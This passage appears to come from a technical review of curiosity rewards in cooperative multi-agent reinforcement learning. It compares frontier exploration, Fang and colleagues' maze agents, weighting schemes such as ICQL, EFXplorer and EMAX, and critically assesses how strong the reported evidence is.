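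This protection depends on an accurate map. The map still relies on camera images, so if the image network mistook a flickering pattern for an opening, it would create a false frontier that could attract the agent. An error in the estimated position would be more serious. An agent whose estimated position was 5 cells too far along would draw familiar walls onto blank parts of its map and earn a reward as if it had explored new ground.

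The reward also does not increase when an agent learns something new in a place it has already mapped. If a door in room 2 opened after the agent had left, or the target moved into a room the team had searched, the reward would give agents no reason to return. Finding a lamp with a regular cycle, or a notice naming the room with the prize, would add nothing to the reward for mapping the surrounding cells. But an unmapped cell adds the full amount even if the walls around it make its contents obvious. Fang and colleagues call the reward a direct estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable if the only question is whether a cell is open or blocked and the maze does not change.

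### Frontier exploration by robots

Robots were exploring in this way long before anyone trained them with curiosity rewards. In 1997, Brian Yamauchi introduced frontier-based exploration for a single robot, which works roughly as follows:

1. The robot divides its map into open, occupied and unknown cells.
2. It marks every open cell next to an unknown one as part of the frontier.
3. It drives to the nearest frontier it can reach, scans its surroundings and updates the map.
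4. It repeats this until it can reach no more frontiers.

Frontier-based exploration needs no training and has covered everything accessible by the time it stops. *Decentralized coordination for multirobot exploration* (Yamauchi, 1999) extended the method to teams whose members share what they perceive but keep separate maps and choose their own frontiers. Because the robots choose independently, two can still go to the same place.

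Later methods score the frontiers instead of taking the nearest. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) reports that the usual criteria include closeness, expected information gain and distance from teammates. *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026) also describes potential-field methods, in which frontiers attract each robot while obstacles and other robots repel it. Fang and colleagues' reward uses almost the same heuristics, although they write that their system does not rely on hand-crafted heuristics for exploration.

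Potential-field methods use these quantities to steer the robot directly, while Fang and colleagues use them to train a policy. Learning could help because a robot that always takes the highest-scoring frontier may finish a nearby corner and then have to cross the whole building. A policy that maximises the sum of future rewards can learn to accept a smaller reward now for a larger total. Planning ahead does not always help, though, because the set of frontiers changes with every new scan, as *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* points out about methods that plan whole sequences of frontiers.

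Learned methods may also have an advantage when sensing and communication are limited. *MARVEL* (2025) argues that frontier methods struggle to evaluate many frontiers when sensors have a narrow field of view, as the cameras in Memory-Maze do. *SLEI3D* (2026) notes that robots exploring unknown places can often communicate only at short range, so more recent work plans when and where they should meet to exchange data.

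*Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Exploration* (Rajasekar and Ratnoo, January 2026) also compresses the maps that robots exchange. Its network reduces a map of 512 × 512 cells to 2,048 numbers, a ratio of 128 to 1, compared with 32 to 1 in the maze system. An adjustable trust parameter sets how much each robot relies on the maps it receives, which limits the spread of errors, but the method doesn't try to predict what a teammate will need. The simulated robots have perfect sensors and always know their exact position, so the system avoids the localisation problem that Fang and colleagues had to solve.

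*Dual-Attention Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network for Multi-robot Collaborative Area Search* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes reliable communication and uses one central policy to assign a goal to every robot. The candidate goals are frontiers and *points of interest*, such as a trapped person whom the robots have spotted but not yet reached. A network compares each robot with each candidate, using distances and where the robots have already been. The policy learns when to stop exploring new ground and go to the targets it has found. This trade-off does not arise in Fang and colleagues' maze, where the search ends at the only target. Zhu and colleagues reward the policy for exploring area and reaching targets, and use no curiosity reward based on prediction.

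### Success rates in the mazes

Fang and colleagues' full system found the target in 72.4% of 10,000 randomly generated mazes, 72.0% of mazes built around a central hub and 66.0% of mazes with long, deceptive dead ends. It also needed fewer steps than the three baselines, in which the agents broadcast everything, broadcast at fixed intervals or did not communicate.

The most striking result concerns bandwidth, the number of bits an agent can send per step.

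| Bandwidth | Full system | Full broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits per step | 73.5% | 67.6% |
| 4 bits per step | 64.4% | 28.6% |

When bandwidth fell by a factor of 32, the full system lost about an eighth of its success rate and full broadcast lost more than half. The reliability of the smaller differences depends on the number of test episodes. The main text refers to 10,000 mazes, but according to the supplement, all results are averages over 100 episodes. With 100 episodes, a success rate of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the 5.9-point lead at 128 bits could be chance, but the 35.8-point lead at 4 bits is too large to be.

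The training may have favoured the full system, because Fang and colleagues gradually lowered its bandwidth from 128 bits to between 4 and 16 and do not describe similar preparation for full broadcast. They also define full broadcast as communication without a bandwidth limit, yet test it under one. In the demonstrations on their project page, full broadcast was also limited to 20 rounds of messages. It mapped the maze much faster at first but lost most of that advantage when the quota ran out. Much of its weakness may therefore come from using up its messages too early, which supports learning when to communicate but does not test the exploration reward.

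The absolute success rates are hard to interpret. *Scalable Multi-Agent Maze Traversal with Local Communication* (2026) notes that a single agent can search an unknown maze with classical methods such as Trémaux's algorithm, which marks passages as the agent walks them. Given enough time, such a search always finds a reachable target, so a success rate below 100% depends on the time limit, which is missing from the supplement's list of settings. Training was also due to stop after 5 million steps or once success on 29 × 29 mazes exceeded 70%, so a result of 72.4% may partly reflect that rule.

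### What the ablations removed

Fang and colleagues removed three parts of the system, one at a time:

- Without communication, the success rate and the team's score for collaboration collapsed.
- Without the network that estimates teammates' positions, the agents collaborated less well and took longer.
- Without the grid-cell network, the maps and the navigation got worse.

None of these ablations removed the curiosity reward, and no test in the supplement did either. All three baselines differ from the full system in how agents communicate. The experiments therefore can't show whether or how the curiosity reward affected the success rate, or which of its three terms mattered.

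Removing the teammate network comes closest to testing the coordination reward, which uses the network's distance estimates. But those estimates also determine which teammates are within range of a message, so worse collaboration without them could come from the lost reward, failed communication or both. Removing communication is just as hard to interpret, because it also removes the map that shows each agent what its teammates have found.

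The task reward may have driven much of the learning. Fang and colleagues write in the main text that the high-level policy learns from intrinsic rewards and not from sparse external ones such as finding the target, but according to the supplement, it learns from the sum of both. The reward for finding the target is 500, with penalties of 0.01 per step and 3 per collision. With two agents, the frontier and coordination terms together add at most 1.5 per decision. Even if an agent received that maximum at every decision forever, a discount factor of 0.99 would limit the total to 1.5/0.01 = 150. Because the path planner takes agents on long trips from the start, teams probably find the target often enough early in training to learn from the 500 directly. In the largest mazes, where they would find it less often, the curiosity reward may matter more.

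Training the same system on the task reward alone would show how much the curiosity reward adds. Replacing the policy with a rule that sends each agent to the nearest frontier would test whether a learned policy was necessary. That comparison would take little extra work, because the system already has the map, frontier cells and path planner that the rule needs.

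## Combining curiosity with the team's task reward

In most experiments, the task and curiosity rewards are closer in size than in Fang and colleagues' mazes, so the weight β determines whether the policy with the highest total reward also completes the task.

### When exploring pays more than finishing

Suppose agent B in the six-room maze knows that the prize, worth 1, is in room 6, and it has time to enter one more room. Its prediction error in room 6 has fallen to 2. In room 4, which it has never entered, it can expect an error of 8. Entering room 6 is worth 1 + 2β and entering room 4 is worth 8β, so the two are equal at β = 1/6.

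| Weight β | Room 6, with the prize | Room 4, never entered | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.40 | Prize |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | Prize |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.60 | Explore |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Explore |

With β = 0.2, B passes up the prize only once, because a second visit to room 4 is worth just 0.8, less than the prize. With any β above 0.2, B stays at the flicker in room 3 for good once it has learned room 6, because 5β is then more than the prize.

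A team can fail at weights that are safe for a single agent. Suppose the team wins the prize only if both agents enter room 6, and agent A goes there half the time. Agent B can then expect only 0.5 from the prize, so it explores if 8β is more than 0.5 + 2β, which is true for any β above 0.083, such as 0.1. Once B explores instead of entering room 6, A expects nothing from the prize, so it compares 2β with 8β and explores too, at any positive β.

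Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a similar collapse in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*. When one agent explores, the team's reward drops, and its teammates often respond by abandoning behaviour that had worked. Takeuchi and Takadama also warn that intrinsic rewards can keep agents from learning to cooperate.

### Fixing or fading the weight

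The simplest approach is to keep β constant, but the range of values that work can be narrow. Son and colleagues tested three values on a task in which eight agents, four at each end, must pass through a narrow corridor to reach goals on the opposite side. A value of 0.1 worked, while 0.02 and 1 did worse.

Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limit in a simulated battle of 27 units against 30. MAPPO without curiosity reached an average return of 0.43. Raising the weight on the curiosity reward to 0.3 reduced the return to below 0.2, and raising it to 0.5 reduced the return to nearly zero.

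The curiosity weight β can also shrink during training. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps. In the example above, this would switch B from exploring to collecting the prize. But the schedule depends only on the number of steps, so the curiosity reward may fade before the team has found any task reward, or remain strong long after.

The final weight of 0.05 still changes the problem slightly. *Minding Motivation* (2025) describes methods that avoid this, including Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which shrinks the intrinsic reward so that by the end of training the best policy is the same as it would be without that reward. A team may still fail to find that policy.

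### Letting a second controller explore

Another solution is to give the curiosity reward to a controller that the team discards after training. *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson, 2019) tests this on a hunt in a grid 41 cells high and 10 wide. Four agents start in the middle row. A prey at the bottom is worth 5 and one at the top is worth 10, but half of the agents' upward moves fail. The episode ends when the agents surround either prey, so a team that catches the easier one cannot go on to catch the other.

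The curiosity reward came from an uncertainty estimate that behaves roughly like a visit count. Every agent received the highest estimate in the team. The estimate is unreliable because the network's features keep changing. The algorithm therefore gradually discounts old visits, and the uncertainty never reaches zero.

The method, Independent Centrally-assisted Q-learning (ICQL), works as follows:

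1. At the start of each training episode, a coin flip decides whether the central controller or the agents' own policies will act.
2. The central controller sees the full state and learns from the task reward plus the curiosity reward.
3. The agents' policies learn from the same stored episodes, but only from the task reward.
4. After training, only the agents' policies remain.

Without the coin flip, the policies would learn only from the controller's episodes, and a single different move could put them in a situation their data doesn't cover.

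Over eight seeds, agents that received the curiosity reward directly learned faster than agents without it but never settled on the best policy. Agents trained with ICQL learned faster still and reached the best policy. Their training episodes still showed the weaker behaviour because the curious controller ran half of them.

This is good evidence that a curiosity reward can speed up learning and spoil the final policy in the same run. It is weaker evidence that curiosity made ICQL learn faster, because the controller also saw the true state, which Böhmer and colleagues think is the most likely reason for the speed. They did not test a controller without curiosity.

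The selector that Iqbal and Sha trained on the task reward also prevents curiosity from ultimately determining what the team does. Both methods need a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can use experience collected by another policy. PPO learns from its own recent experience, so teams trained with MAPPO, its multi-agent version, need a different solution.

### Giving steadier signals a larger weight

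Oh and colleagues change the weight in two ways, over time and between agents. The first rule lowers the common weight as the team's return rises:

$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(R_{\text{target}}-R)}}$$

Here R is a running average of the team's return, $R_{\text{target}}$ is the return at which the weight is halfway down, and κ sets how sharply the weight falls.

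The second rule multiplies this weight by a factor $h_i$ for each agent. If agent i's recent intrinsic rewards have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then

$$q_i = \frac{\mu_i^2}{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}, \qquad h_i = 1 + \lambda\,(q_i - 0.5)$$

with limits on $h_i$, usually 0.1 and 2. The parameter λ sets how strongly the quality score $q_i$ counts, and it is 3 on the corridor task. An agent with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a score of 0.8 and a factor of 1.9. If the standard deviation is 2, the score is 0.2 and the factor is 0.1. With a common weight of 0.5, the first agent explores with a weight of 0.95 and the second with 0.05.

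The score measures steadiness, not usefulness. In the six-room maze, an agent that keeps watching the flicker receives 5 each time, so its score is 1 and its factor reaches the limit of 2. An agent that learns a new room receives 8, 4, 2 and 1, which gives a score of 0.66 and a factor of 1.49. The rule would therefore strengthen the incentive to keep watching the flicker.

This problem does not arise in the tests because the intrinsic reward there is not based on prediction error. It uses *successor distance*, which measures how hard it is to get from state x to state y:

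$$d(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

where p(y | x) is the discounted share of future time that an agent starting at x spends at y. If the share is 0.2 for an agent that starts at y and 0.02 for one that starts at x, the distance is 2.3. The reward is the distance to the agent's current state from the nearest state it has already visited in the episode. On the corridor task the states are positions, so random patterns on a wall would have no effect.

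The table shows average returns over ten seeds. The baseline without curiosity is MAPPO for the first four tasks and IPPO, whose agents don't share a critic, for the three walking tasks.

| Task | No curiosity | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 8 agents | −1,477 | −259 | 190 |
| Tag, 6 predators | 3,622 | 3,542 | 4,930 |
| Battle, 8 against 9 | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
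| Battle, 27 against 30 | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.447 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,940 |
| Four-legged robot carrying a ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,846 |
| Running robot with six joints | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,870 |

Compared with a fixed weight, the two rules raised the return by 39% on tag and by 17% and 20% on the four-legged robot. They made almost no difference on the battles. On the corridor, Oh and colleagues count the results as statistically tied despite an apparently large gain, and the fixed-weight runs had a standard deviation of 708.

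On the corridor, the differences between agents' weights seem to matter more than the fall in the common weight over time. Without those differences, the average return was −552. Oh and colleagues describe the common weight as close to its minimum by the final return of 190, but the formula, with the settings for this task, still gives 0.46 out of a maximum of 0.5. When they raised the target return to 1,000, which by the formula should keep the weight at its maximum throughout, the method did just as well, with a return of 198.

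When Oh and colleagues replaced successor distance with RND, the average return on the corridor was −1,626, no better than without curiosity. A visit count reached −1,097 and a reward for varied actions −1,297. Oh and colleagues explain that these rewards give all agents similar quality scores, which leaves the second rule no differences between agents to use. These tests used five seeds and a smaller λ of 1.5, so they don't show how well RND would do with settings chosen for it.

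### Exploring only as far as the task allows

EFXplorer, the method of Son and colleagues, drops β. It maximises the intrinsic reward while keeping the team's task return at least as high as under its current policy. The *epigraph form*, a standard way of rewriting such a problem, adds a variable $z_i$ to be maximised, here called the exploration budget. In practice the budget acts as a quota of novelty that agent i should collect.

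At every step, the algorithm compares two quantities and takes the smaller:

$$\min\{A_{\text{ext}},\; S_i\}$$

$A_{\text{ext}}$ is the *advantage* of the team's action, or how much more task reward it is expected to bring than the current policy would on average. $S_i$ is the novelty that agent i can expect to collect from now on, minus its remaining quota. The smaller of the two determines which reward the agent learns from at that step.

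| Task advantage | Novelty beyond the quota | The agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Task reward |
| −0.5 | 2 | Task reward |
| 0.5 | −1 | Curiosity reward |
| −0.5 | −1 | Curiosity reward |

In these examples, an agent ahead of its quota learns only from the task reward, so it gives up exploration that hurts the team. In the last row, the method is less conservative than its description suggests, since an agent far behind its quota learns from curiosity even when the action hurts the team. EFXplorer removes the explicit weight, but the scale of the two rewards can still matter. Multiplying every task reward by ten would turn the −0.5 in the last row into −5, and the agent would then learn from the task reward.

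The quota rises with the team's success. After each round of training, the algorithm picks the episode with the most novelty from the parallel episodes whose task return beat a running reference, and moves the quota part of the way towards that episode's novelty. If the quota is 6, the episode's novelty is 10 and the update rate is 0.5, the new quota is 8. If no episode beat the reference, the quota stays the same.

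Son and colleagues prove that the task return cannot fall if the minimum is never negative at any step the team takes. Training only approximates this condition. One source of error is the use of experience from the old policy to evaluate the new one, and their bound on this error grows with the number of agents. With eight agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and policies that each change by 1%, the bound is about 32 times the largest possible advantage, so it guarantees little.

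The main evidence for EFXplorer is learning curves over five seeds, on battles, robot-coordination tasks and small 2-D worlds. It improved on MAPPO, IPPO and several exploration methods, but the curves give no single figure for the gain. In a comparison with fixed weights, EFXplorer was competitive on all the tasks, while the fixed weights worked only when set to the right value. Fixing the quota at zero stopped exploration, and fixing it at a high value broke up the team's cooperation.

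EFXplorer also uses successor distance, and replacing it with RND, a count or an entropy reward made performance worse. Performance also fell when novelty was computed from each agent's observations instead of its own state, which Son and colleagues attribute to teammates' changing behaviour appearing in the observations. They designed the corridor themselves, and Oh co-wrote both papers, so the two studies' agreement on RND is not fully independent.

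### Adding Random Network Distillation to cooperative learners

RND did better in a card game. In Hanabi, a team builds up sequences of cards together, and each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players must therefore work out what a teammate's hint implies. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran, in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), trained PPO agents on a weighted mixture of three rewards:

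$$r = 0.495\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.01\,r_{\text{learned}} + 0.495\,r_{\text{RND}}$$

The learned reward comes from a network that the algorithm adjusts so that training on its output raises the task score. The network needs some task reward to learn from, and RND was meant to help the agents find it.

The mixture had the highest average score over ten seeds. A rank test gave p = 0.013 against plain PPO and p = 0.011 against PPO with the learned reward but no RND. Against PPO with RND alone, it gave p = 0.061, so the study does not establish that the learned reward added anything. The best weight for the learned reward was also the smallest value tried. Most of the gain probably came from RND, but Jayakody and colleagues do not report a test of RND alone against PPO, which would check this directly.

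Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of RND depends on the learning algorithm. They started from QMIX, which combines the agents' individual values into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises. This makes it easy for each agent to choose its best action, but it keeps QMIX from solving some tasks. Suppose two agents earn 12 if both choose action A, lose 12 if only one does, and get 0 otherwise. Whether A is a good choice depends on what the teammate does, and QMIX settled on the outcome worth 0.

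Hu and colleagues removed the restriction, changed how the algorithm estimates future rewards, and added RND, computed from the full state. On three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, this version beat QMIX and two related methods over five runs. Their ablations give a less flattering picture of RND:

- RND did not consistently help standard QMIX and tended to slow it down.
- Removing the restriction without the other two changes made performance very poor on one of the hardest maps.
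- On two further StarCraft maps, the full method learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at about the same level.

The ablations do not include the full method without RND. The gain may therefore come largely from the new estimate of future rewards.

### Using uncertainty to choose actions

A team can avoid the conflict between rewards by leaving the reward alone and using uncertainty only to decide what to try. EMAX, published in 2025, does this. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent five value networks, each trained on different samples of the same experience. During training, agent i chooses the action with the highest value of

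$$\text{mean}_k\, Q_i^k + \beta\,\text{std}_k\, Q_i^k$$

where $Q_i^k$ is the kth network's estimate of the return. All five learn from the task reward alone, so β affects which data the agents collect and not what they aim for.

Suppose two agents must lift a heavy object together. Lifting has sometimes worked and sometimes failed, so agent 1's five networks estimate its value at 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. All five put walking away at 0.5. With β = 1, adding the standard deviation as a bonus raises lifting's score to 0.89, so the agent tries it. In tests, the agent drops the bonus and takes a majority vote. Three networks prefer walking away, so it would walk away until it had better evidence that lifting works.

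Schäfer and colleagues argue that the networks disagree most where the result depends on a teammate, which is where a team most needs to explore. In a food-collecting task, the networks disagreed more about picking up food that requires several agents once the agents sometimes succeeded. For QMIX, the disagreement fell again once they almost always succeeded.

Adding EMAX to three algorithms raised their final return across 21 tasks with a shared reward, with five runs per task. The increase was 60% for independent Q-learning, 47% for a method that adds up the agents' values, and 538% for QMIX. The QMIX increase is so large partly because plain QMIX had a return of zero on several tasks. The gains were smallest in the three tasks with frequent rewards. In a simulated warehouse, where rewards are rare, independent Q-learning with EMAX beat every baseline on four of six tasks. Those baselines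 included MAPPO and EMC, which rewards errors in predicting Q-values.

Uncertainty explains only part of EMAX's results. It also averages the networks' estimates to stabilize training, and both the averaging and the majority vote helped in ablations. Replacing the uncertainty bonus with ε-greedy exploration clearly lowered the return on the task where the researchers tested this, so the bonus contributed there.

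### How strong the comparisons are

In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, plain MAPPO beat all three exploration baselines on tag and in both battles. One of them scored 216 on tag, compared with 3,622 for MAPPO. A new method that beats such baselines may therefore improve only slightly on MAPPO. In the two battles, the new method's gains over MAPPO were 9% and 4%.

The tuning also leaves room for doubt. Oh and colleagues chose settings for their own method and the baselines from two or three candidates, using a single run for each. This is fair to all the methods, but one run is weak evidence on the corridor, where some methods' results vary by hundreds of points between runs. Their table also lists six settings that differ between tasks, although the method is meant to reduce the tuning of one setting. Jayakody and colleagues tuned only the reward weights, with three seeds, and took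 all other settings from earlier work.

Such gains are hard to confirm with few runs. On the corridor, the two rules beat the fixed weight by 449 points. With ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 235, so the gain is just under two standard errors. With five runs, as in the tests of EFXplorer, EMAX and the modified QMIX, the standard error would be about 332.

Few of the studies isolate the effect of the curiosity reward. Oh and colleagues compare the same algorithm with and without it, and their results support a real benefit on the corridor and the four-legged robot. But neither their study nor those by Hu and colleagues and Jayakody and colleagues trained a team on random rewards, the control that Mahankali and colleagues used to test RND.

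The largest gains came in tasks where a team that follows the task reward directly gets stuck, and these are not always tasks with rare rewards. In the corridor, the agents receive a reward at every step based on their distance from the goal, but they block the entrance if they all head straight for it. Böhmer and colleagues had to add the mountain to their hunt because, in the original version, the prey wandered at random and the agents met it often enough to learn the best policy without directed exploration.
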